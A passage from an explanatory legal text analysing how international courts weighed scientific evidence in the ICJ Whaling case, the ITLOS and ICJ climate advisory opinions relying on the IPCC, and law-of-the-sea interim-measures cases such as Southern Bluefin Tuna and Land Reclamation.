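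In the third step they calculated how many whales each item would need, based on the accuracy required, the smallest change the researchers wanted to detect, and the number of years allowed for detecting it. Australia accepted the equation they used. The figures below are for a decline in the share of mature females that are pregnant, assuming it starts at 90%.

| Yearly decline to detect | Whales per year, six-year study | Whales per year, twelve-year study |
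|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,617 | 213 |
| 1.5% | 663 | 87 |
| 2% | 348 | 45 |
| 3% | 138 | 18 |

The number of whales needed each year to detect a trend is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the annual change and to the cube of the number of years. Detecting a decline of 1.5% a year takes 663 whales a year over six years, or 3,978 in all. Over twelve years it takes 87 a year, or 1,044 in all. The twelve-year period would have spared about three-quarters of the whales, but the researchers would have learned of any decline six years later.

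In the fourth step, the researchers chose a sample size for each item. For pregnancy they recommended between 663 and 1,617 whales, enough to detect a decline of 1.5% or 1% over six years. In the fifth step, they chose one total for the species. Most items seemed to need between 800 and 1,000 whales, so Japan settled on 850, which it thought would give reasonable accuracy without harming the stock.

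The two sides disagreed mainly about these last two steps, the choice of six years and the choice of 1.5% rather than 2%. Using 2% would have cut the figure to 348. In the research plan, Japan gave detailed reasons for only one of the six items, age at sexual maturity. In court it first explained the six years by the need for at least three data points from each research area, since the fleet visited each area every other season. It then suggested that the period matched the Scientific Committee's review of JARPA II, withdrew that explanation, and said that the period matched the review period for the IWC's method of setting catch limits. The judges had no basis for calling six years unreasonable, but they were troubled by the shifting explanation and by how largely unexplained choices kept leading to about 850. Australia argued that Japan had started from 850 and worked backwards, and the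 Court found that the missing explanations lent support to this theory.

The targets for the other two species, fin and humpback whales, were harder to defend. The researchers used a twelve-year period for both, which reduces the required sample size. Even so, they calculated that they needed at least 131 whales of each species a year to detect the change they had specified in age at sexual maturity. The target was 50 of each, and Japan never explained the difference.

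Problems with the fin and humpback samples also undermined the minke target. Japan had justified doubling the minke catch by saying that JARPA II, unlike JARPA, would model competition among whale species. Such a model needs usable data on every species in it, but the fin and humpback samples were too small, and their results would come six years after those for minke whales. Judge Greenwood, who voted with the majority, thought the increase in the minke catch was difficult to justify without the competition model.

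The judges compared the figure in one part of the plan with that in another, as a lawyer might with a contract. They did not have to decide whether 663 whales were scientifically better than 87, and said they were in no position to.

### The rest of the record

The Court listed seven elements that could show whether a programme was reasonable in relation to its objectives, and JARPA II did badly on nearly all of them.

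| Element | Evidence on JARPA II |
|---|---|
| Decision to use lethal methods | No study of whether non-lethal methods could replace some of the killing |
| Scale of the killing | 850 minke whales a year, up from 400, plus two more species |
| Method of choosing sample sizes | Detailed reasons for one minke item in six; fin and humpback samples too small |
| Targets compared with actual catches | Minke: 853 in the first season, about 450 a year on average, 170 in 2010–11, 103 in 2012–13. Fin: 18 in seven seasons. Humpback: none |
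| Time frame | No end date |
| Scientific output | Two peer-reviewed papers, after about 3,600 minke whales had died |
| Co-operation with related research | Evidence only for the earlier programme, JARPA |

On the first element, the Court accepted that nobody can examine a whale's stomach contents or internal organs without killing it. But Japan had acknowledged a duty to give due regard to IWC recommendations on non-lethal methods, and it claimed to kill no more whales than it considered necessary. One judge asked what analysis supported that claim. Japan produced a one-page summary from 1997 of a disagreement within the Scientific Committee, and an unpublished paper from 2007 about JARPA. The 2007 paper described lethal methods as "more desirable" because they could recover the cost of the research.

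Japan attributed its low catches to a fire on its main ship and to the anti-whaling group Sea Shepherd ramming its vessels. It also said that the chair of the IWC had asked it to spare humpbacks and that the main ship could not haul large fin whales aboard. The judges thought sabotage could have contributed, but noted that Japan had caught only 505 and 551 minke whales in the two seasons before the incidents it described.

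Japan also argued, probably correctly, that the shortfall did not ruin the research, because it could run the study for longer or accept less precise results. Judging by the table of pregnancy rates, sampling about 450 whales a year for six years would have been enough to detect a decline of between 1.5% and 2% a year. But then it is hard to see why the plan called for 850. If 850 were necessary, Japan should have revised the failing plan. Instead, it kept the same objectives and targets every year.

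The timing also counted against Japan. The Scientific Committee did not complete its final review of JARPA until December 2006, a year after JARPA II began. Japan wanted to avoid a gap in its data, but the judges asked why it had not kept to the old maximum of 440 minke whales a year while it waited. The fleet took 853 in JARPA II's first season. The Court found that this gave weight to Australia's claim that Japan's priority was to keep whaling without a pause.

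JARPA II produced little scientific output for the number of whales killed. Its two peer-reviewed papers used data from seven and two whales respectively, and neither concerned the programme's objectives. Japan replied that nobody could evaluate the results before the first periodic review. The judges accepted that the main output would come later, but still found the output after eight years limited.

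In 2012 the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency told a parliamentary committee that the programme was needed for "a stable supply of minke whale meat". This might have been Australia's best evidence if the court had been judging intent. But the court applied an objective test, so the statement played a small part. The judges used it mainly to answer Japan's argument that commercial whalers, unlike researchers, hunt only valuable species.

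### What the scientists conceded

Three scientists testified after filing written statements. Australia called Mangel and Nick Gales, chief scientist of the Australian Antarctic Program. Japan called Lars Walløe, an emeritus professor at the University of Oslo who advised the Norwegian government on marine mammals. The other side's lawyers cross-examined each of them, and several judges also questioned them.

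Australia's experts accepted that killing whales can have a place in research, so Australia was left to dispute the scale of the killing and the reasons for it. The Court found that lethal sampling was not unreasonable in itself.

Walløe's concessions did far more damage to Japan's case. He stated that Japanese scientists had not always given "completely transparent and clear explanations" of their sample sizes. He testified that the fin whale proposal was "not very well conceived". Most of the population lived north of the research area and the ships could take only the smaller animals, so the sample could not be random. In oral testimony he called the six-year period for minke whales "arbitrary". He also had the impression that funding had influenced the sample sizes, though he saw nothing wrong with that. He still thought the programme had produced valuable information and that the minke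 target was about the right size, but the Court never saw his calculations for the target.

The judges relied on the experts mostly where they agreed, or where one spoke against the side that had called him. The finding that Japan's sample sizes lacked transparency rested partly on agreement between Mangel and Walløe. Mangel's opinion that a smaller catch would give nearly the same accuracy carried weight because Japan did not refute it. Where the experts contradicted each other, as on whether ear plugs give reliable ages, the Court called the question a matter of scientific opinion and did not decide it. The judges had also avoided choosing between models in Pulp Mills, but in 2014 they could tell which disagreements they could safely leave open.

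The Court remarked that it "did not hear directly" from the Japanese scientists who had designed JARPA II. They could perhaps have explained the 1.5% and 131 figures, but they would also have had to answer questions about them.

### The votes and the order

On 31 March 2014 the Court found by twelve votes to four that the JARPA II permits did not fall under Article VIII. By the same majority, it found that Japan had breached the zero catch limits and, in relation to fin whales, the ban on factory ships and the ban on commercial whaling in the sanctuary. The permits themselves breached the zero limits because each authorised a catch above zero, so the breach extended to humpbacks even though Japan had killed none.

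The majority did not find that JARPA II was commercial whaling. It read the three bans as covering all whaling except genuine research and subsistence hunting by aboriginal peoples, because otherwise some undefined kinds of whaling would fall outside every rule in the treaty. Two of the bans mention only "commercial" whaling, and Judge Mohamed Bennouna of Morocco objected in his dissent that the Court should have had to show that JARPA II was commercial. The majority's reading made Australia's task much easier, because once Japan lost the research exemption, Australia did not have to prove why Japan had really wanted the whales.

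The Court ruled in Japan's favor on one point, finding by thirteen votes to three that Japan had met its duty to submit the research plan to the Scientific Committee for review.

The judges ordered Japan to revoke any existing JARPA II permits and to grant no more under that programme. They refused Australia's request for a general order against whaling that was not for research, because the treaty already forbade it. They said they expected Japan to take account of their reasoning if it considered new permits.

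### Deference, good faith and the burden of proof

Judge Hisashi Owada of Japan wrote the fullest defence of deference. According to the summary of opinions that the International Court of Justice issued with the judgment, he argued that the convention gives the power to decide on research primarily to the state, and that the Court must presume good faith unless there is "hard conclusive evidence" against it. He also thought the majority had taken the WTO standard out of context. The Appellate Body had used it to stop panels from making their own scientific assessments, but in his view the Court had made its own assessment. He cited an earlier ICJ judgment on river traffic between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, in which the Court said that a general assertion that a regulation is unreasonable is not enough.

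The WTO comparison hurts Owada's case more than it helps. Even on his reading, the state's reasoning has to be coherent, and a plan that requires 131 whales and then sets a target of 50 without explanation is not. A court can see this without making its own scientific assessment. Judge Keith, who voted with the majority, used much the same deferential standard, asking whether Japan's decision was "justifiable" rather than justified, and found no coherent scientific reasoning behind the central choices. Owada declined to answer the criticisms of the programme one by one because he thought doing so would repeat the Court's mistake. This is consistent with his position, but it leaves the gap between 131 and 50 unexplained.

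A test based only on good faith would have made the scientific whaling exemption almost impossible to review, since evidence of bad faith is usually in the government's own files.

Judge Ronny Abraham of France objected that the majority had required Japan to explain itself at every step and had ended up with nothing more than doubts. He would have accepted the programme as research unless there was a manifest mismatch between its aims and means. The majority's conclusion does read as if Japan had to prove its case, since the Court held that the evidence "does not establish" that the programme was reasonable. Four years earlier, in Pulp Mills, the Court had made Argentina prove its allegations.

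The two cases can be reconciled. Japan was claiming an exemption, so it had to justify itself, as the United States had when it claimed self-defence in *Oil Platforms*. Japan also knew why it had chosen its numbers, which Australia could not know. The majority should have given these reasons openly. It said only that it would "look to" Japan for an explanation, and never mentioned the burden of proof.

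Abraham's point about doubts also has some force, because several of the many doubts in the judgment come from the same flaw. The small fin whale sample, the low fin whale catch and the mismatch between the six-year and twelve-year periods all undermine the competition model, so they should not count as three separate reasons. But that flaw was serious enough by itself to defeat Japan's main justification for doubling the minke catch.

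Abraham also argued that denying Japan the exemption necessarily called its good faith into question. That does not follow legally, because a badly reasoned plan fails an objective test even if the government sincerely believes in it. Many readers will still have understood the judgment as an accusation of bad faith.

### The role of the Scientific Committee

All four dissenters thought the Court had done work better suited to scientists, and three of them pointed to the treaty's own bodies as the alternative. Yusuf had the best evidence for this view. The Scientific Committee reviewed JARPA II in 2005 and did not recommend against it, although it had objected to South Korean and Soviet proposals in 1987 and 1990. In 2012 it recommended using data from both JARPA programmes in its model of minke populations. Yusuf asked why it would do so if JARPA II were not for scientific purposes.

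The Committee's silence in 2005 is weak evidence, because it generally does not adopt the majority's view when its members disagree. Yusuf himself noted that 63 of its 195 members refused to take part in the review, because Japan had proposed the new programme before they had finished assessing the old one. The Committee's later use of the data is better evidence, but it shows that the whales yielded useful data, when the question was whether the research needed 850 of them. One of Yusuf's other examples, the humpback data that the Committee found useful in 2013, came from non-lethal sampling.

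He would have preferred the Court to ask whether the ban on commercial whaling, the sanctuary and changing attitudes had narrowed the right to kill whales for research. The judges would then have been deciding a legal question rather than a statistical one. The outcome could also have been much worse for Japan, since the Court might have restricted lethal research however well Japan designed it. The majority did not take this approach because it had refused to read Article VIII either narrowly or broadly.

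### Did the Court define science after all?

Judge Yusuf called it paradoxical to hold that JARPA II was scientific research but not "for purposes of" scientific research, and Judge Owada thought the distinction was artificial. Yusuf wrote that Japan could not have "simply stumbled into" research activities if it had not designed the programme for research.

The distinction makes more sense when applied to quantity. Suppose a hospital runs a real study that needs 90 blood samples, takes 850, and sells the rest. The study is genuine, but it does not justify most of the samples. By this logic only the excess killing was unlawful, yet the Court rejected the permits as a whole. It had little choice, because it did not know how many whales the research justified. Yusuf complained that the majority had called the sample sizes larger than reasonable without identifying a reasonable size or a method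 for finding one. A court can find a number unsupported without knowing the right one, and that was enough to deny the exemption. But the majority also found the number too large, which requires more evidence. For that it relied on Japan's own claim that it could manage with fewer whales and on Mangel's unrefuted opinion.

Another version of the criticism is that the Court applied criteria it had rejected. The judges refused to make peer review part of the definition of research, but then found that Japan's programme had produced too few peer-reviewed papers. They also refused to hold that researchers may kill only as a last resort, yet faulted Japan for not studying non-lethal alternatives. Other factors they considered, such as a fixed time frame and co-operation with other institutes, are also things a good research manager would look for.

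The charge is partly right. The judges did rely on a view of how competent research works, and they could hardly have judged whether a research design was reasonable without one. But Mangel's definition would have automatically failed a programme without peer review, whereas the Court's list of evidence allows such a programme to pass if the rest of the evidence is good. The drawback is that governments cannot tell in advance how much weight each element carries. The judges never ranked the seven elements, so nobody can say whether JARPA II would have passed if, for example, its sample sizes had been well explained but its output just as small.

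### Would a better-written plan have passed?

Much of the judges' criticism concerned missing documentation, though they conceded that a lack of transparency does not necessarily mean that a choice lacks scientific justification. A government could respond to the judgment by hiring better statisticians, commissioning a study of non-lethal methods, setting an end date and giving a reason for every number, and its programme might still kill just as many whales. This possibility soon became a practical question, because Japan drew up a new research plan later in 2014.

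The weakest point in the Court's test is the choice of objectives, which the Court said it would not judge. A government that wants a large catch could declare that it must detect a 1% decline in pregnancy rates within six years. The standard equation would then call for 1,617 whales a year, as the table of pregnancy rates shows, and the design would fit the stated objective.

The judgment offers some protection against this, because a state has to show why its sample size is reasonable "when compared with other possible sample sizes that would require killing far fewer whales". It would therefore have to explain why a 1% decline matters and a 2% decline does not. Judges who promise not to assess an objective's importance will find it awkward to press that point, but an expert under cross-examination would have to answer it.

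The word "implementation" in the test gives the stronger protection against a false claim of scientific purpose, because the other side can compare a detailed plan with what was done. Once a government has written that it needs 131 fin whales a year for twelve years, it has to catch them, change the plan or explain why not, and each of these leaves a record. A government trying to fake a research programme would therefore have to carry out most of the research. This check is slow, because a court has only the plan to judge before a programme starts. JARPA II had run for more than eight years by the time of the judgment, and most of the evidence on its catches and output did not exist when the first ships sailed.

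## Relying on a standing scientific body: the climate advisory opinions

The Scientific Committee of the whaling commission was too divided to give the ICJ an agreed view of Japan's research. On climate change, judges could turn to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN's environment and weather agencies set up in 1988 to assess the science for governments. ITLOS (21 May 2024) and the ICJ (23 July 2025) both relied on it in unanimous advisory opinions about states' duties over greenhouse gas emissions.

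### How the IPCC writes an assessment

The IPCC reviews published research and does none of its own. Every five to seven years its authors assess thousands of papers, in three working groups that cover the physical science, the effects of climate change and ways to cut emissions. Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists, and the elected bureau of each working group picks the authors from the nominees and other experts.

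Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. Review editors check that the authors have dealt with the comments. Representatives of the 195 member governments must then agree on a short Summary for Policymakers line by line, while the authors make sure the wording still matches the underlying chapters. Governments accept the chapters themselves without negotiating each line.

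IPCC reports either state a finding as fact or qualify it with a term that has a fixed meaning. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. A separate confidence scale, from very low to very high, reflects the amount of evidence and how well it agrees.

The IPCC's likelihood terms are hard to match to a court's standards of proof. The IPCC treats human responsibility for global warming as a fact, but calls human influence "very likely the main driver" of the rise in sea level since 1971. A probability of 90% easily meets the balance of probabilities standard but is probably too low for a judge who must be fully convinced. An advisory case has no burden of proof, so the ICJ could repeat both findings without asking which standard they met.

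### What the judges adopted

ITLOS's *Request for an Advisory Opinion* (2024) has a 21-paragraph section on the science. According to Heidar, an ITLOS judge, the tribunal observed that most participants recognised the IPCC's reports "as authoritative assessments of the scientific knowledge on climate change", and it explained the confidence levels and how governments endorse the reports. Verfassungsblog notes that the tribunal relied on a 2019 IPCC report for the ocean's role as "a fundamental climate regulator". Rioseco (2025), in *The ITLOS Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and International Law*, considers the tribunal's extensive use of scientific materials and outside legal rules its most decisive choice of method.

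The ICJ went slightly further. In the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), the Court said it would rely primarily on the IPCC reports, "which participants agree constitute the best available science". It adopted these findings, among others:

- Human activities have "unequivocally" caused global warming, which reached 1.1°C above the 1850–1900 level in 2011–2020.
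- Between 3.3 and 3.6 billion people are highly vulnerable to climate change.
- Risks and damage grow with every increment of warming, and are higher at 2°C than at 1.5°C.
- Developed countries produced 57% of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019, and the least developed countries 0.4%.

Neither court recorded any state disputing the basic science. The participants, which included large oil exporters, argued instead about legal questions, such as how much freedom states have in setting their own targets and whether anyone could trace a particular harm to a particular state.

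On 26 November 2024, six days before the hearings opened, the judges invited a group of past and present IPCC authors to explain their main findings. Carbon Brief's *What the world court's landmark opinion means for climate change* reports that Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, attended with eight other scientists, and calls the private meeting "unusual".

Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma objected in 2010 to the Court's undisclosed advisers. Their objection also applies to a private meeting, because even a careful scientist has to choose which results to emphasise. It is weaker here because the Court disclosed the meeting and cited published IPCC pages for the findings it adopted. Still, the judges could have put the same questions to the scientists in open court, where the participants could have replied.

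### From findings to duties

ITLOS relied on the IPCC's findings to decide that greenhouse gas emissions count as marine pollution. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea does not mention climate change, but it defines marine pollution as people putting substances or energy into the sea, directly or indirectly, with harmful effects. The IPCC found that carbon dioxide dissolves in seawater and makes it more acidic, that the ocean absorbs much of the extra heat, which is a form of energy, and that both damage marine life. The convention's existing duties to prevent pollution therefore applied. According to the ITLOS press release *Tribunal Delivers Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 31* (2024), states must determine the necessary measures "objectively", taking into account the best available science, so a government's own opinion that it is doing enough is not sufficient.

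The ICJ relied on customary law as well as treaties. Customary law requires a state to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the environment, and the more probable and serious the harm, the more the state has to do. Judges usually decide what due diligence requires by looking at one state's circumstances. In 2025 the Court also set a general standard, because it regarded the risk to the climate as "indisputably established" and common to all states. It called the standard "stringent", as ITLOS had the year before, according to *ITLOS clarifies state obligations under UNCLOS in relation to climate change*, published by IISD, a sustainable development think tank.

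The Court also held that due diligence requires states to actively seek the scientific information they need to assess a risk, and that new findings can make the standard more demanding. A state that lacks the means to obtain or act on the science may not be at fault, while a rich state must do more than a poor one. Due diligence also includes the precautionary approach, which judges had already developed in cases about the sea.

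The phrase "deep, rapid, and sustained" began in a scientific finding and became part of a legal requirement. The IPCC wrote that emissions cuts of this kind would noticeably slow warming within about two decades. In 2023 the parties to the Paris Agreement, the main climate treaty, recognised that limiting warming to 1.5°C requires such cuts, amounting to 43% by 2030 compared with 2019. The ICJ then held that due diligence includes adopting rules designed to achieve them. The same phrase appears in the ITLOS opinion and in a third climate opinion, according to IGSD's textbook supplement *International Environmental Law and Policy 6th Ed Supplement Climate Change AOs* (2026).

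Similarly, governments chose the 1.5°C limit with the IPCC's work before them. In the Paris Agreement, they undertook to hold warming "well below" 2°C, but only to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. In 2021 and 2023, the parties resolved to aim for 1.5°C, citing its smaller impacts. The ICJ treated those decisions as agreements about what the treaty means, which courts must take into account, and concluded that 1.5°C is the parties' "primary temperature goal".

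That conclusion restricted how states write their national climate plans, which they must renew every five years. The Court held that each plan must reflect the state's highest possible ambition and make an adequate contribution to the goal, and that the plans together must be capable of achieving it. Some participants had argued that the content was up to each government. As with Japan's whaling permits, the judges found limits on a choice that the treaty seemed to leave to the state.

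The IPCC considers it more likely than not that warming will reach 1.5°C before 2040, even if emissions are very low. But the Court held that states must make their best efforts to stay within the limit and do not have to guarantee that result, so passing 1.5°C would not by itself prove that any state had broken the law.

Science also cannot determine how states should divide the effort. Suppose three states emit 50, 30 and 20 units a year and the total has to fall by 43%, to 57 units. Equal percentage cuts would leave them with 28.5, 17.1 and 11.4 units. If the first state is rich and caused most past emissions, a fairer split might be 20, 20 and 17. The Court said that a state's past emissions, development and circumstances all matter, but it gave no formula. A judge could safely reject a plan that no reasonable division would permit, such as a large increase by the richest state, but most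 real plans will be harder to judge.

### Causation and one state's share

The General Assembly had asked about the legal consequences for states that had caused significant harm. The ICJ judged no particular state, but it rejected two arguments about causation that would have decided later cases in advance. Some participants argued that nobody could prove causation because so many states emit greenhouse gases, while others wanted the Court to presume it.

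The Court held that causation is not needed to find a breach. A state that never submits a climate plan has broken the Paris Agreement even if no one can trace a flood to that failure. But an injured state that wants compensation must show a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the wrongful act and the damage. This means establishing first whether climate change caused the event, and then how far a particular state is responsible for the resulting damage. The Court thought that scientific evidence could often settle the first question. It left the second to future cases, and admitted that the causal link is "more tenuous" than with local pollution.

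A hypothetical claim shows how much the parties could still dispute. A storm does $1 billion of damage to an island state, and scientists attribute 40% of the damage to global warming. The respondent has produced 5% of all past emissions. Multiplying these figures gives $20 million. But the Court said the wrongful act is the failure to control emissions, not the emissions themselves. If a fifth of the respondent's emissions resulted from that failure, the figure drops to $4 million. The respondent's experts could dispute every number, and might also argue that damage does not rise in proportion to emissions.

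The answer also depends on when the duty began, which the Court left open. About 58% of all human emissions up to 2019 came before 1990, the year of the IPCC's first report. A court that counted only emissions after that report would leave out more than half of the total.

In Pulp Mills, the Court treated the mill's 0.08% share of the river's phosphorus as insignificant. In 2025 it removed the defence that a state's own contribution is too small, holding that the duty to prevent harm can apply to activities that are insignificant in isolation if their combined effect is serious. It added that an injured state may sue one responsible state without suing the rest. This differs from Judge Tomka's view in the disarmament cases that the Court could not judge one nuclear power without the others.

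### Why this was easier than Pulp Mills or Whaling

The experts in Pulp Mills disagreed about how water moved past one factory over a few days, and the parties in Whaling disagreed about why one government needed 850 whales. No standing body had published an agreed answer to either question. For the climate opinions, the courts needed only general facts about the planet, which thousands of papers had already addressed.

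The lack of an accused state probably mattered as much. A government loses little by accepting that humans are warming the planet if nobody is asking what it owes. If an island state sued that government for storm damage, the government would have good reason to hire experts and dispute the study that linked the storm to warming.

Governments had also approved the summaries, so a state that attacked one would have been disputing a text it had helped to negotiate. The ICJ had said in 2005 that it pays particular attention to statements unfavourable to the speaker's own state. An oil exporter's agreement to a sentence attributing warming to fossil fuels is strong evidence for the same reason. Courts cannot expect to have summaries like these in most technical fields. The UN's scientific panel on AI, for example, was created only in 2025.

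### Are the judges handing over their job?

A court that defers to a scientific body lets people who are not judges influence the result. This is more worrying when "best available science" is itself a legal standard, because a new IPCC report could increase a state's legal obligations without a new treaty.

The best defence of relying on the IPCC is that states wrote the standard. Under the Paris Agreement, they undertook to cut emissions in accordance with the best available science, so a court that consults the IPCC is applying the treaty. The judges also decided legal questions that the IPCC had not, such as whether the damage was "significant harm" in law, whether heat is pollution, and what due diligence requires.

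The Court was less careful with the definition of climate change. The IPCC's definition includes natural changes, while the 1992 UN climate convention covers only changes that people cause. The Court called the two definitions "consistent". The difference hardly matters for global warming since 1850, which is almost entirely human-made. It could matter a great deal in a claim about a single drought, where a respondent would first argue that natural variation was the cause.

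Government approval also has a drawback, because governments have most reason to keep out the information a court would need to calculate one state's share. In 2014, for example, they removed an IPCC summary's figures on emissions grouped by countries' income. The ICJ took its figures on regional shares from the body of an IPCC report, which governments do not edit line by line, and referred to other studies for individual states.

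In a contentious case, judges should start from the IPCC's findings but let either side challenge them with expert witnesses. The Court allowed for this by calling the reports authoritative "at the time of their publication". The 2023 report rests mostly on papers from 2021 or earlier, so a later study of a particular region could well be better evidence.

### The vote in 2026 and later use

The UN General Assembly adopted the request for the ICJ opinion without a vote in 2023. On 20 May 2026, 141 states voted for a General Assembly resolution welcoming the opinion and calling on states to comply with the duties it described. Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen voted against, and 28 states abstained, according to IISD. As IISD reports it, the United States objected on legal rather than scientific grounds, saying that the resolution treated non-binding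 conclusions as binding and interfered with each state's right to manage its own energy policy. Iran, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States had filed written statements in the case.

The resolution does not bind states either. Northeastern University's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* argues that it still matters, because international law rests on consent and the vote shows that most states accept the Court's account of the law. That is fair, though the eight opponents include some of the largest emitters and oil producers. United Nations University's *Request for an Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2024, since updated) lists the next steps as a report by the Secretary-General on ways to improve compliance and a further debate at the Assembly's 83rd session, which IISD dates to 2028.

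Critics have complained that the opinion is too general to use, but Papadaki (2026) thinks its generality has made it easier to use. Her paper, *In a general manner*, recounts that Judge Yusuf accused the Court of reformulating a question that was really about harm by some states to more vulnerable ones, and that Judge Georg Nolte of Germany compared parts of the opinion to the Delphic oracle. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts statements of international law, has already drawn on the opinion in its work on due diligence and on reparations. One of its reports interprets the Court as favouring global sums, like the one Uganda had to pay the Congo, when many states share responsibility. Such sums would let judges award compensation without working out each state's exact share.

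The European Court of Human Rights drew on the ICJ opinion in October 2025, in a case about Norwegian licences for Arctic oil exploration. The court held that a state must assess the emissions from burning the oil, as well as those from extracting it, before approving production. It found no violation by Norway, and did not have to decide how much damage the oil would cause or to whom.

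## Deciding under scientific uncertainty in the law of the sea

Governments had agreed on the basic climate science before judges had to rely on it, but disputes about the sea more often reach a tribunal while scientists still disagree. Scientists may not know whether a fish stock is recovering or close to collapse. If judges wait for better evidence, they in effect let the fishing continue, and the fleets may destroy the stock before the data are clear.

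When the science is uncertain, applicants usually invoke the precautionary approach, but for different purposes. Some argue that a plausible risk obliges the other state to take protective measures. Others want an interim order on weaker evidence than a final judgment would need, or want the other state to prove that its activity is safe. Tribunals have accepted the duty to take protective measures and have granted interim orders on modest evidence, but they have not reversed the burden of proof.

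Interim orders are easier to get under the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea than at the ICJ. The ICJ looks for a risk of irreparable harm to one side's rights. Under the convention, a tribunal can also act to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. When a dispute goes to arbitration, ITLOS can issue an order while the states are still choosing the arbitrators, if the matter is urgent and the arbitrators appear at first sight to have jurisdiction.

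### Southern bluefin tuna

Australia, Japan and New Zealand manage the southern bluefin tuna, a valuable and slow-maturing fish, under a treaty they signed in 1993. Its commission sets national quotas by agreement. The last agreed quotas were 6,065 tonnes for Japan, 5,265 for Australia and 420 for New Zealand. Japan wanted a larger total catch, which the other two opposed. In 1998 Japan began "experimental fishing" on top of its quota without their consent, and planned three more annual programmes from 1999.

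All three governments accepted that the stock was at its lowest recorded level but disagreed about whether it could recover. Scientists estimate a stock partly from how many fish the fleets catch for a given effort, which tells them little about areas where nobody fishes any more. Suppose the ocean has 100 squares, ships fish in 60 of them, and the catches imply 10 units of tuna in each. The stock is 1,000 units if the other 40 squares are just as full and 600 if they are empty. Japan said its experiment was necessary for a more reliable estimate and would not threaten the stock. Its opponents said the extra catch could endanger the stock's existence.

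Australia and New Zealand began arbitration in July 1999 and asked ITLOS for interim measures two weeks later. Japan argued that the dispute was scientific rather than legal. If the tribunal disagreed, Japan asked for six more months of negotiation, with a panel of independent scientists to settle any remaining disagreements. In the *Southern Bluefin Tuna Cases* (1999), ITLOS found that the differences also concerned points of law. The judges heard one expert, the fisheries scientist John Beddington, whom Australia and New Zealand called and Japan's lawyer cross-examined. They issued their order 28 days after receiving the request.

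The judges said they could not "conclusively assess the scientific evidence", but held that the three states should act with "prudence and caution" and that measures were urgent. By eighteen votes to four, they ordered each state to keep within its last agreed quota and counted Japan's 1999 experimental catch against its share. An experimental catch of 1,500 tonnes, for example, would have left Japan 4,565 tonnes. By twenty votes to two, they barred further experimental catches unless the other states agreed or the catch counted against the quota.

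The judges used quotas that all three governments had once accepted, so they did not have to work out a safe catch themselves. That made the order easier to defend legally than scientifically, because nobody had shown that the old quotas would let the stock recover. The order also could not bind fleets from outside the 1993 treaty, whose catches had grown considerably since 1996.

Australia and New Zealand had asked for an explicit instruction to follow the precautionary principle, but the judges left the phrase out. Judge Tullio Treves of Italy argued in his separate opinion that precaution is inherent in interim measures, whose purpose is to keep the facts from changing before the final decision. He also thought that a measure could be urgent if it was needed to stop a slow trend towards collapse, even if no single season would cause the collapse. His explanation fits what the tribunal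 did better than the order's own brief reasoning.

In August 2000 the arbitrators held, by four to one, that they had no jurisdiction, so they never ruled on the scientific questions. Under the 1993 treaty, members choose how to settle their disputes, and a case can go to court only if all of them agree. The majority read this as excluding the compulsory procedures of the 1982 convention. Kenneth Keith, who later sat on the ICJ in Pulp Mills and Whaling, dissented. The arbitrators also revoked the interim order, which had restricted Japan for just over eleven months.

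In 2006, reviews of Japanese market data indicated that Japan's fleet had for many years caught far more tuna than it reported, and the commission roughly halved Japan's quota. Both sides had therefore argued from flawed catch records in 1999. Cross-examining Beddington could not have revealed the error, because it was in the data that all the scientists used.

### Nuclear fuel and reclaimed land

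In 2001 Ireland asked ITLOS to stop the United Kingdom from starting up a plant at Sellafield, on the Irish Sea, that would make mixed oxide (MOX) reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium oxides. Ireland feared radioactive discharges, accidents and attacks on shipments. It argued that the precautionary principle required the United Kingdom to show that no harm would follow, and that the principle should also influence how the judges assessed urgency. The United Kingdom replied that the risk of pollution was infinitesimally small and that Ireland had not proved otherwise.

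ITLOS refused to halt the MOX plant. It considered only the short period before the arbitrators could take over, and it saw no urgency in that time because the United Kingdom had promised that the plant would cause no extra shipments by sea before the following summer. In the Southern Bluefin Tuna case, by contrast, both sides agreed that the stock was in serious trouble, and fish caught that season could not be returned to it.

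The judges did order the two governments to consult on monitoring and on ways to prevent pollution. They held that the duty to co-operate is a fundamental principle in preventing marine pollution, and that prudence and caution required Ireland and the United Kingdom to exchange information about the plant's risks. The plant opened as planned. The arbitrators then suspended the case because the European Union's own court might have jurisdiction over parts of it. That court held in 2006 that Ireland should not have taken the dispute elsewhere. Ireland withdrew, and no tribunal ever ruled on the discharges.

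Malaysia's request in 2003 was more successful. Singapore was extending its coastline at both ends of the Straits of Johor, at Tuas and around the island of Pulau Tekong, and Malaysia said the works were damaging its waters. The arbitrators were due to take over one day after the ITLOS order. The judges held that this short interval did not decide the matter, although a strict reading of urgency would have ruled out any measures. According to its press release, the tribunal considered that the works might harm the marine environment, and that prudence and caution therefore required the two states to set up ways of assessing the effects (ITLOS, 2003).

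The judges unanimously ordered the two governments to appoint a group of independent experts to study the works and propose remedies within a year. In the meantime, they ordered Singapore not to build in ways that might irreparably prejudice Malaysia's rights or seriously harm the environment. *MFA Spokesman's Comments on Judgement by the International Tribunal*, from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, stressed that the tribunal had not stopped the works and that the two sides had already agreed to a joint study after a meeting in August. The order's main contribution was probably to give that study a deadline and a legal basis.

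Malaysia and Singapore each named two of the four experts. The experts commissioned modelling from the Danish hydraulics institute that Bolivia later hired in the Silala case. Their study found some harmful effects on Malaysian waters, and the two governments used it to negotiate a settlement, which they signed in April 2005. Under the settlement, Singapore changed the planned shoreline at Pulau Tekong and compensated Malaysian fishermen, and Malaysia dropped its case.

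A joint study has an advantage over the rival reports in Pulp Mills because both governments accept the measurements before they know which side the results will favour. It suits projects that engineers can still redesign. The United Kingdom had already built its plant, so an expert group could have recommended changes to how it ran, but moving it would have been difficult.

### A duty to act on plausible risks

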